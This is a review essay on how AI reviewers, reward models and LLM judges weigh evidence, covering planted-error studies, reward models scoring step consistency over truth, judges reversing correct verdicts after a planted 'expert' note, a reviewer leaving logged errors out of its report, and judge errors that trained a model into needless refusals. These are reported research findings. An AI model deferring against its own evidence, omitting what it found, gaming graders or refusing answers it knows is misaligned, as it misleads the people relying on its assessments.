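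The features that researchers have varied sometimes affect AI reviewers' ratings. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, put different names and institutions on the same economics papers. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rated the papers higher when they carried the names of top male economists or elite institutions than when they carried no names. Alharbi found no effect of institution with two other models. Leysen and colleagues took 150 submissions to a 2027 conference and changed only the statement disclosing the authors' use of AI. All six of their AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, but none changed its ratings significantly when the statement said that AI had helped with the writing.

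*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer than any other study to reversing results. It took short summaries of evidence that supported a hypothesis and made opposite versions by reversing the direction of the effect, keeping every other detail the same. It then measured how much each version, and the two together, changed a model's belief in the hypothesis. This tests whether a model combines evidence consistently, but the model is not asked how well the research was done, which is the judgement that changed when Mahoney swapped two curves.

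Lee suspects that models have absorbed the literature's preference for positive results. To test part of this, Lee proposes asking them to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start. This would measure the models' expectations rather than their reviewing, but a reversal experiment would need that measurement too. An experimenter could judge whether a lower rating for an unwelcome result was reasonable only by asking for the model's forecast before showing it the paper.

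The reviews themselves would be cheap. Leysen and colleagues ran every reviewer twice on each version, to separate the effect of the statement from ordinary variation between runs, and paid an average of 5.8 cents per review. At that price, reviewing three versions of 150 papers twice each would cost about $52 per model, or about $260 with the most expensive model they used. The harder part is rewriting every table, caption and paragraph to fit the new result. If one sentence still describes the old result, a lower score may only reflect that contradiction.

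## Planted errors and the AI reviewers of 2026

Dycke and Gurevych measured how reviews changed but did not check whether any review mentioned the planted error. Several researchers checked this in 2026, mostly with newer models, and their best systems reported between 70% and 81% of the errors. Reviewers in the *Annals* and *BMJ* experiments reported only a quarter to a third of the major errors, but those were different errors in different papers, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

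### How many errors the systems reported

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to two commercial review services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, found the most errors, 71, and the service Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30.

The models easily caught Litvak's first set of errors because they were so basic, and Litvak needed several attempts to produce errors subtle enough to distinguish the systems. The 71% rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors GPT-5.5 would find in an ordinary paper. Litvak also warns against drawing conclusions from a difference of a few errors between systems.

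Nguyen and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared whole review programs on 24 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 found the most planted errors, 71.6%, when run inside OpenAIReview, a program that checks a paper one passage at a time against a running summary of its definitions and claims. It found 59.8% when it reviewed the whole paper at once. Weaker models gained more from the program. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, went from 31.0% to 55.8%. Reviewer3 found 26.5%, close to its result in psychology, but it makes only a handful of high-priority comments per paper rather than listing every fault.

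Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, all newer than the models' training data. The errors were misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics and general problems such as a broken cross-reference, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. In astrophysics, the best of the 12 systems was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built. It found 70.6% of the errors. Skepthical runs code, checks algebra by computer and fetches cited papers. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 81.1%, and Skepthical's 76.7% was not significantly different. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

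We don't know how well any of this applies to errors that researchers make by accident. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and no model found more than about 21% of them. But the models tested were from early 2025 or before, so the low figure may reflect their limitations as much as the difficulty of the errors.

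The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Litvak ran in June 2026. Nobody appears to have published detection rates for the stronger models released since. Newer models don't always find more errors. Opus 4.8 found 52 of the errors Litvak planted, while Opus 4.6 found 59, perhaps because Opus 4.8 made fewer comments (227 against 310).

### Errors that consist of missing text

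Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, all of which were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. Without this information, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the most favorable one.

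Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. Many honest papers lack such a statement, and a reviewer who always demanded one would be right about Litvak's altered paper for no reason specific to that paper. Still, a careful reviewer would probably ask about it, and the omission shows how hard it is to notice missing evidence.

The results of Zubeldia and colleagues fit this pattern. The subtle general errors they planted were things like typos. The clear ones included references to evidence that did not exist, such as a remark that certain measurements had performed badly in "preliminary checks" that the paper never reported. On average, the nine capable systems in machine learning caught 71% of the subtle errors but only 45% of the clear ones, even though some of the clear ones were much more serious problems with the evidence. They caught 81% of the blatant errors, such as an abstract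 that contradicted the paper.

### What instructions and tools change

Alharbi's brief instruction to cross-check numbers and figures raised two older models' detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%, but Alharbi did not report how many false alarms came with the improvement.

Zubeldia and colleagues did count false alarms. They gave the same models three prompts: a single sentence asking for a referee report, a 471-word version that named the four kinds of error to look for and gave brief examples, and a 5,946-word version containing the full instructions that Skepthical's components use. The table shows the share of planted errors found in astrophysics papers, with the false-positive rate in brackets. The false-positive rate is the share of a system's complaints about papers without planted errors that a panel of AI judges considered clearly false.

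| Reviewer | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |
| Claude Code, using Opus 4.7 | 28.8% (7.4%) | 53.1% (16.7%) | 61.0% (3.5%) |

Given the one-sentence prompt, the three models' detection rates ranged from 11.9% to 60.5%. Testing only Gemini with that prompt would have suggested that AI reviewers hardly check anything, while testing only GPT-5.5 would have suggested nearly the opposite.

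Naming the kinds of error gave GPT-5.5 and Opus all or nearly all of their improvement in detection, but it also made every reviewer in the table raise false alarms much more often. The long instructions removed most of these false alarms, but not in machine learning, where the two longer prompts led to similar false-positive rates for the three models.

The last row shows that a reviewer with access to tools doesn't always use them. Claude Code is a coding agent that could run Python and download papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it only read the paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than the same model did without tools. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts over the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the numerical errors, more than any other system.

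### Why fetching cited papers helped in only one field

Zubeldia and colleagues give an example of a misreported citation. A paper correctly reported a rate of 14.3% from an earlier study, and the planted error changed this to 16.5%. Nothing else in the paper contradicted the new number, so to catch the error a reviewer had to open the earlier study or already know what it found.

Skepthical was the only system required to fetch the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. Skepthical picks out up to ten important claims that rest on a citation, plus up to three that look suspicious, and downloads the cited papers. A model then compares each claim with the paper it cites, under instructions not to use outside knowledge of the subject. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the misreported citations, and no other system found more than 26.7%.

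The fetching seems to explain Skepthical's lead. Skepthical reported 21 of the 45 citation errors, and its citation check identified 11 of them. The other ten, found only in other parts of its review, are 22% of the 45, about the same share as the better systems found without fetching anything. The citation check missed errors mostly because it had never selected those claims for checking.

In machine learning, the advantage disappeared. Skepthical found 53.3% of the misreported citations, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each found 57.8% with the long instructions and no access to the cited papers.

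Part of the reason is that the errors were easier. In machine learning, 14 of the 45 were mistakes that anyone familiar with the field could reject, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. Only four were like this in astrophysics. To see how much this mattered, Zubeldia and colleagues recalculated the machine-learning results as if the mix of errors had been the same as in astrophysics. The average for the three models without tools had risen from 16.7% in astrophysics to 47.4% in machine learning, and with the same mix it would still have been 39.6%. So easier errors account for only about a quarter of the increase. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the rest to the models knowing the machine-learning literature better. (Claude sorted the errors into groups in a single pass, so the split is approximate.)

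A model that checks a citation from memory compares the claim with what it expects the cited paper to say. This works well when the expectation is right. But the model would probably accept a false claim that matches its expectation, and it might flag a true claim that is surprising. Making the model read the cited paper should reduce both risks.

This is a guess, because these studies measured detection and did not vary whether a paper's conclusion was one that the reviewer expected.

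### Whether the criticisms are correct

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and found 71 of the planted errors. With less reasoning, it made 704 comments and found 66. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we don't know how many of the other comments were justified. Some may have been, since the original papers presumably had faults of their own.

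*SciReview* (2026) tested models on research texts in which experts had planted conceptual errors. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false positive disqualified a review. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule, so which model looked better depended on how false positives were scored.

Most systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had false-positive rates below 10%, but the panel of judges counted a complaint as false only if it was clearly wrong and put doubtful cases in a separate category. The judges agreed only moderately about general complaints, and no human checked their verdicts on false positives. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. The panel rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

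For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and then judged whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

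| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in 13 for the best human. The AI reviewers' wrong criticisms often came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material spread across long files, or treating small issues as serious. But when the AI reviewers were right, their points tended to matter more.

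I would not put much weight on that last result, because Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged about nine. A reviewer limited to five has a reason to leave out the trivial ones. The limit also means we can't use these figures to vouch for a system that makes 51 comments on a paper.

The scientists' judgements of correctness were noisy. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 85.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because both rated most criticisms as correct. Such noise tends to shrink differences between reviewers, so the true gap between the best humans and the AI reviewers may be larger than the table shows.

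Users of a public version of OpenAIReview also complained about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues report that users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and that an AI judge classified 109 of the disliked comments as false positives. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so these votes are weak evidence about the rest.

### Pooling several reviewers

Different models miss different errors. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together found 91 of Litvak's 100 errors, and adding the two commercial services raised this to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar gain when they combined six models inside OpenAIReview. Together, those models found 83.3% of the errors.

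The most useful addition to GPT-5.5 in Litvak's test was Refine, the tool that the American Economic Association's journals use to look for technical mistakes. Refine found only 57 errors by itself, at about $50 per paper, but GPT-5.5 had missed many of them.

All 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would have had practically no misses in common, so some errors are difficult for all of them. Adding more reviewers of the same kind is unlikely to help with those.

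Pooling also combines the false alarms. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been repeats, but somebody would still have to sort through all the comments. Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured how many of the pooled comments were wrong.

AI reviewers also make the same criticisms as each other more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same thing in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans.

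These percentages exaggerate the difference, because longer reviews produce many more pairs of criticisms to compare. If two AI reviews make four criticisms each and share three, they have three matches among 16 pairs, or 19%. If two human reviews make nine each and also share three, they have three matches among 81 pairs, or 4%. In this example, the AI reviewers still share three-quarters of their criticisms and the humans only a third, so a second AI reviewer adds fewer new criticisms than a second human would.

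A panel of three AI reviewers would also be a poor replacement for three human ones. It commented on 83% of the things the human reviewers criticised, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time.

### Reporting an error without lowering the verdict

The age of the models explains some of the difference between a 70% detection rate and Dycke and Gurevych's finding that broken reasoning left reviews essentially unchanged. Dycke and Gurevych used models like GPT-4o-mini with ordinary reviewing prompts, and Alharbi's older models also found few errors under those conditions.

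But the errors were also harder to find. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 of the damaged papers from the earlier experiment and counted how often a review listed the planted error as a weakness. Three review programs built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from 2026, found between 15% and 21% of the errors. The paper's own system, also called ProReviewer, did best with 27%. These rates are far below those in the other 2026 studies, although Fang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 on these papers.

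ProReviewer runs on a small model with eight billion parameters. It logs the paper's claims, marks each as supported, weak or invalid, and revises these labels as it reads further. Fang and colleagues also trained a version of DeepReviewer, one of the systems in the 2025 experiment, on the same small model and the same papers. That version found only 5% of the errors. Model size therefore doesn't fully explain the poor results of specially trained reviewers, and a system that has to keep track of claims can do much better.

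The two kinds of study also measure different things, because a reviewer can report an error without lowering the score much. If a system reported 21% of the errors and lowered the score by a quarter of a standard deviation each time, the average score would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, too little for Dycke and Gurevych's experiment to detect.

A reviewer may notice an error but not report it. Fang and colleagues found errors that ProReviewer had recorded in its log but left out of the final review. An experimenter can see such omissions directly in an AI system's log, but can only suspect them with human reviewers.

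Scores can also rise while error detection gets worse. When Alharbi gave the models a paper's figures as well as its text, the scores from one model, Qwen2.5-VL, rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of ten, while its detection rate under the ordinary prompt fell from 11% to 6%. The surgeons who saw famous authors' names were similarly more generous without checking any better.

Litvak, Nguyen and colleagues, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not compare the scores or recommendations a paper received with and without the planted errors. Their studies give good evidence that recent systems can find many such errors, but they do not measure the evidence effect. If the errors hardly affect the score, these systems could still help an editor who reads the comments, but not one who sorts papers by score.

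## Reward models given altered or missing reasoning steps

Researchers mainly learn what affects a reward model's score by changing a solution and scoring it again. They have done this mostly with mathematics problems, where the reasoning steps are the evidence and the final answer is the conclusion.

### Training on answers and training on steps

An outcome reward model learns from solutions with a label z, which is 1 if the final answer matches a stored correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. For each question and solution, the model outputs a number r between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. Training adjusts the model so that its estimates fit the labels better. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give the usual measure of misfit, the cross-entropy loss:

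L = −Σ [z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)]

The sum covers all solutions in the training data. When the answer is right, only the first term counts, and the loss grows as r approaches 0. When the answer is wrong, only the second term counts, and the loss grows as r approaches 1.

Suppose a tutoring programme has 12 tutors with five pupils each, and eight pupils leave. A solution for the number remaining reads: "12 × 5 = 62. 62 − 8 = 52. The answer is 52." Both calculations are wrong, but the first is two too high and the second two too low, so the final answer is right and the solution's label is 1. A reward model that misses both errors and scores the solution 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A model that detects them and scores it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, so training pushes its score towards that of the model that missed them.

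Training on final answers therefore rewards checking the steps only indirectly, because most wrong steps lead to wrong answers and a model that can spot them will predict the labels better. But the model may predict the labels nearly as well from easier-to-detect signs, such as whether the solution resembles other correct ones or whether the answer matches the model's own prediction.

A process reward model learns from a label for each step and estimates the probability that the solution is correct up to that step. In the example, both calculations get the label 0, so a score of 0.9 for the first one gives a loss of 2.30. Developers get step labels from human annotators or from an automated search. The search continues the solution from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer, so its labels still depend on final answers.

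### Removing steps and changing the question

Xu and colleagues had a language model write 32 solutions to each problem in several mathematics benchmarks. They measured how much a reward model's score changed, in either direction, when they removed the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or all of the steps so that only the final answer remained. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing all the steps changed them most.

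This result is partial evidence against the idea that the model rewards the answer alone, because such a model would have given the bare answer about the same score as the full solution. But a process reward model trained on worked solutions may give an odd score to any input without steps.

Xu and colleagues also take the small effect of removing the question as a sign that reward models do not really understand the problem. This is less convincing because most solutions repeat the numbers they need, and a human grader could see that 12 × 5 is not 62 without reading the question.

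In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the solution but changed the question, either by replacing its numbers with random ones or by swapping in the question from another problem. Both edits changed the scores more than removing the question did, and replacing the numbers changed them most. A good checker's scores should change in both cases, since the solution no longer answers the question, but they should change at least as much for a completely different question as for different numbers. Here they changed less, which suggests that the model's scores depended partly on whether the numbers in the question and solution matched.

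One process reward model with only 1.5 billion parameters produced all of these scores. Xu and colleagues used larger models, though still small ones, to choose the best of several solutions. The table shows how many percentage points this choice added to accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with taking a single solution. (Two of the printed averages do not match the benchmark results behind them, so the table uses recalculated ones.)

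| Reward model | Intact input | No question | No first half | No second half | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5 billion | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Skywork process model, 7 billion | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama outcome model, 8 billion | 10.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.8 | −0.9 |
| Llama process model, 8 billion | 8.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.6 |

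The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions by a model that was already good at these problems, so there was little room for improvement, and differences of about a point may be due to chance. The Llama models' results are more informative because they chose among eight solutions by a much weaker model. They lost about a quarter of their benefit when the question was removed and all of it when the question was replaced with the wrong one, so they did use the question when they had one. Even a perfect checker would have lost all its benefit with the wrong question, since every solution would be wrong for that question.

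The Llama outcome model kept three-quarters of its benefit without the second half of each solution's steps, which would normally include the final answer. Although its developers had trained it on final answers, it could often pick a good solution from the first half alone.

So these reward models respond to the steps, but largely to whether the steps are consistent with each other and with the question, which is different from checking whether each step is true. Xu and colleagues deleted steps and mismatched questions, but never inserted a false step that reads well.

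### Plausible wrong steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report how often five models accepted steps labelled right and steps labelled wrong in the PRMBench benchmark. GPT-4o is a general language model, and the other four are process reward models with seven billion parameters. The last row shows one of these after retraining.

| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
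|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B, retrained | 87.3% | 47.1% |

Qwen-PRM-7B, the main model in the study, detected only about 31% of the wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this leniency to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled solutions, only 14.2% of the complete solutions are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are, because a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error. A model that cannot tell whether a step is right will minimise its cross-entropy loss on this data by giving the step a score of about 0.73, which most users would treat as a pass.

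GenPRM-7B does not fit this account, since it rejected most wrong steps, but it also rejected nearly half of the right ones. The gap between the two columns is about 26 percentage points for both GenPRM-7B and Qwen-PRM-7B, so GenPRM-7B was stricter but about equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues retrained Qwen-PRM-7B on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same opening, one right and one wrong. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the right and wrong steps, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scoring every step highly does not lower it. Many of the wrong steps were later steps from the same solution, presented too early.

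The retraining widened the gap between the columns from 26 to 40 points, so it did more than make the model stricter. The paired comparisons seem to have been important, since the model still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps when Agrawal and colleagues enlarged the training data but kept the ordinary loss. Even with the paired comparisons, the model accepted nearly half of the wrong steps.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

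Right answers reached through faulty reasoning, like the tutoring solution with two cancelling errors, are common in difficult mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked mathematics graduate students to read solutions to competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Of 146 problems with a definite answer, the models got 117 right (80.1%), but their reasoning was sound on only 58 (39.7%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they got 13 of 31 right, none with sound reasoning.

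Most of the unsound solutions contained logical fallacies or guesses, such as trying a few cases and assuming the pattern continues. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training on outcomes. That is plausible, but they did not compare these models with similar ones trained another way, and people also guess when a problem asks only for a number.

They also tested whether LLM judges could identify the unsound solutions, and reported F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of a judge's rejections that are correct. These scores are hard to interpret by themselves. In one part of the dataset, 26 of the 56 solutions were unsound, so a judge that rejected everything would have an F1 score of 63%. Five of the seven judges scored below that.

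For some judges, only one combination of correct detections and false alarms fits the published score. QwQ-32B detected 7 of the 26 unsound solutions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 30 sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, detected 19 and wrongly flagged 9.

Giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a list of error types to look for helped more than having it judge each step separately. With an ordinary prompt, it detected 16 of the 26, with 9 false alarms. Judging each step separately left it at 16. When Guo and colleagues gave it the list, it detected 22, with 12 false alarms. Combining the two methods also gave 22, with 10 false alarms.

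More recent judges do well when the reasoning is obviously broken. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used 500 questions with two correct answers each, one explained more clearly than the other. A language model then rewrote the clearer explanation to make its reasoning chaotic while keeping its conclusion, and the judge compared the two answers again. A judge that takes the reasoning into account should switch to the other answer. This comes close to measuring an evidence effect, although the judge only chooses between two answers, so there is no score that can fall.

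Five judges from 2026 switched in 89% to 97% of cases. GPT-4o, from 2024, switched in 97%, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo switched in only 62%, so it often preferred an explanation that made no sense. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, but they tested eight models with a similar form, which return a probability for each option instead of text. These switched in 88% to 99% of cases.

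The test was easy. For example, one rewritten explanation calculates the price of a pen by dividing by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. Judges also saw an undamaged explanation beside the damaged one, whereas a reward model usually scores one solution at a time. A judge could therefore pass this test and still miss an unjustified guess in an olympiad solution.

Every answer in this test was correct. Guo and colleagues included wrong answers but did not put the same flaw in the reasoning for both right and wrong ones. Neither experiment can therefore show whether judges miss more flaws when they judge the answer to be correct. An experimenter could easily test this with the tutoring example by keeping "12 × 5 = 62" and comparing a version that ends in 52 with one that ends in 54.

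### Letting the judge read the reasoning

Showing the reasoning to a judge that cannot tell whether an answer is right might help it decide, or might lead it to accept a wrong answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports examples of both. Judges assessed a small model's answers to 500 factual questions, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing the long reasoning that preceded it. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct.

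| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weakest judge in the table became much more likely to accept wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much better at rejecting wrong answers, but also rejected 44% of the right ones. Tu and colleagues point out that a right answer can follow from flawed reasoning, and that a judge asked only about the answer should still accept it. A reviewer of a research paper, however, should not accept flawed reasoning just because the conclusion is right. Developers therefore need to tell a judge whether it is grading the answer or the argument.

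When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the judges, even the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading it, perhaps because its mistakes were better written. The judges in this study had to give a verdict without first working through the problem, so they may do better in ordinary use.

Tu and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of fluency from that of truth. They inserted four irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning. In one version all four were true, such as the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days. In the other all four were false, such as the statement that the orbit takes 100 days. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with the original reasoning, 18.4% with the true sentences and 23.4% with the false ones. The interruption evidently lowered its acceptance rate, but making the sentences false did not lower it further. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate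 fell from 91.0% to 61.0% with the true sentences and to 47.6% with the false ones.

A judge could reasonably ignore the false sentences, because they had nothing to do with the question. Still, GPT-4o's response fits the pattern in Xu's experiments, where a break in the reasoning affected the verdict a great deal and the truth of the inserted sentences affected it much less.

### What a trained model inherits from its judge

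In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a judge's errors spread to a model trained on its rewards. They trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each model received a reward of 1 when the judge accepted its answer, 0 when the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

When a grader accepted an individual wrong answer, the model learned to repeat it for that question, but its behavior on new questions changed little. In one test, the grader accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary rule with no pattern the model could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, which is what chance would produce.

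A judge's mistakes did spread when they covered a whole category of questions. One strict judge, itself a language model, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. After training with this judge, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 such capitals that were not in its training questions and that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

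They confirmed the cause by copying another set of verdicts from a judge and changing only the 12 about former states. The model refused 5% of the capitals in the new questions when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall accuracy and overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges doubted the same answers.

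A judge's taste in style also spread. Graders that favoured long answers produced models that gave longer answers to new questions.

If reasoning steps work the same way, a judge that overlooks one wrong calculation may do little harm beyond that problem. A judge that regularly accepts a certain kind of bad argument, such as generalising from three cases, could do much more harm, because the model can reuse the argument on new problems. This is a guess, since Yue and Vance graded short answers without reasoning, and the errors that spread across a category were wrongful rejections, not wrongful acceptances.

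Agrawal and colleagues offer more direct evidence about steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model once with rewards from Qwen-PRM-7B and once with rewards from the retrained version, which accepts fewer wrong steps. The model solved 31.2% of a set of school mathematics problems with the original rewards and 42.5% with the retrained version's. It also improved on two sets of competition problems but did slightly worse on two other sets, so the benefit is not yet reliable.

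### When checking the outcome is enough

Many developers would reply that none of this matters when a computer can compare the final answer with the correct one. A fluent argument cannot change the result of an exact comparison, and a developer who only needs correct answers loses nothing if two errors in a solution cancel out.

A calculation by Agrawal and colleagues supports this reply. Suppose a fraction p of a model's solutions are correct, and a checker passes every correct solution and a fraction α of the wrong ones. If a developer generates many solutions and picks one that the checker passes, the chance that it is correct approaches

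p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.4 and α = 0.3, the chance that an accepted solution is correct is 69%, however many solutions the developer generates. With an exact check, α is zero and the chance is 100%. If an otherwise exact checker wrongly rejects some correct solutions, the developer only has to generate more solutions.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on school mathematics, rewarding it either for a correct final answer or for calculations that matched those in a reference solution. Rewarding the calculations led to more correct answers (63.7% against 53.8%). But on a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was valid in only 22% of cases, compared with 40% when the model was rewarded for the final answer. With so few questions, that difference may be due to chance, but the result does not support the assumption that rewarding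 steps produces better reasoning.

The reply fails when someone needs the reasoning to be sound. Of the 146 solutions that Guo and colleagues collected, 88 had unsound reasoning, and an exact check of the answer would pass 59 of those 88 (67%). Putting these figures into the formula, with sound solutions counted as the correct ones, gives 50%, so a developer who selected solutions by their answers would get sound reasoning only about half the time, even with a perfect answer key. Another 58 problems in the dataset asked for a proof, so the argument itself had to be graded.

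Supposedly exact checks can also be inexact. On one set of questions, Yue and Vance's answer key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because the wording did not match. One model trained with this key said "I don't know" to 70% of new questions and scored lower than before training. Four of the other model's six training runs produced a model that said "I don't know" to everything. Wrongful rejections may only slow a developer who is choosing among finished solutions, but they can do lasting damage to a model in training.

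A research paper usually has no stored answer to compare its conclusion with, so readers need the evidence to decide whether to believe it. A tutoring study with a faulty analysis may happen to reach a true conclusion, but the analysis gives readers no good reason to accept it. The same applies to an AI agent's report that its code works, although a judge with tools can sometimes check by running the code.

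## An AI judge with tools that is told what to expect

A judge that can query a database or run tests may still change its verdict because of what it is told beforehand. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four agentic judges a note reporting the verdict of an earlier review that never happened. The most affected judge reversed an average of 40% of the verdicts it had got right without the note.

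Notes like this can reach a judge without anyone trying to mislead it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that an earlier score can stay in a judge's input as a tag on revised work, a label from a previous stage or the result of a self-evaluation.

### One database, two verdicts

The judges were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Qwen3-235B from Alibaba and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI. Each judge assessed about 980 agent records from five sets of tasks: changing databases, organising files, researching questions on the web, working in a command-line terminal and fixing software bugs. Automatic checks had already established whether each agent succeeded.

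Brown and colleagues had each judge assess every record three times without a note and took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the record three more times with a one-sentence note that attributed the opposite verdict to a confident expert. The note was therefore right about the agent's work only when the majority verdict had been wrong.

The harmful flip rate is the share of correct majority verdicts that became wrong when the judge saw the note, and the helpful flip rate is the share of wrong ones that became correct.

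In one task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their identification numbers and required fields, and compared individual records with the task data. It passed the agent with a confidence of 0.99. With an expert's note saying that the agent had failed, the judge made the same checks, then counted the rows again to reconcile its results with the expert's claim. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success but that it would "defer to the expert's judgment", and it failed the agent with a confidence of 0.7.

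The table shows the results for all five task sets together.

| Judge | Correct without the note | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% (287 of 747) | 65% (150 of 232) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% (196 of 691) | 42% (120 of 289) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% (169 of 707) | 46% (126 of 273) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% (78 of 731) | 33% (81 of 247) |

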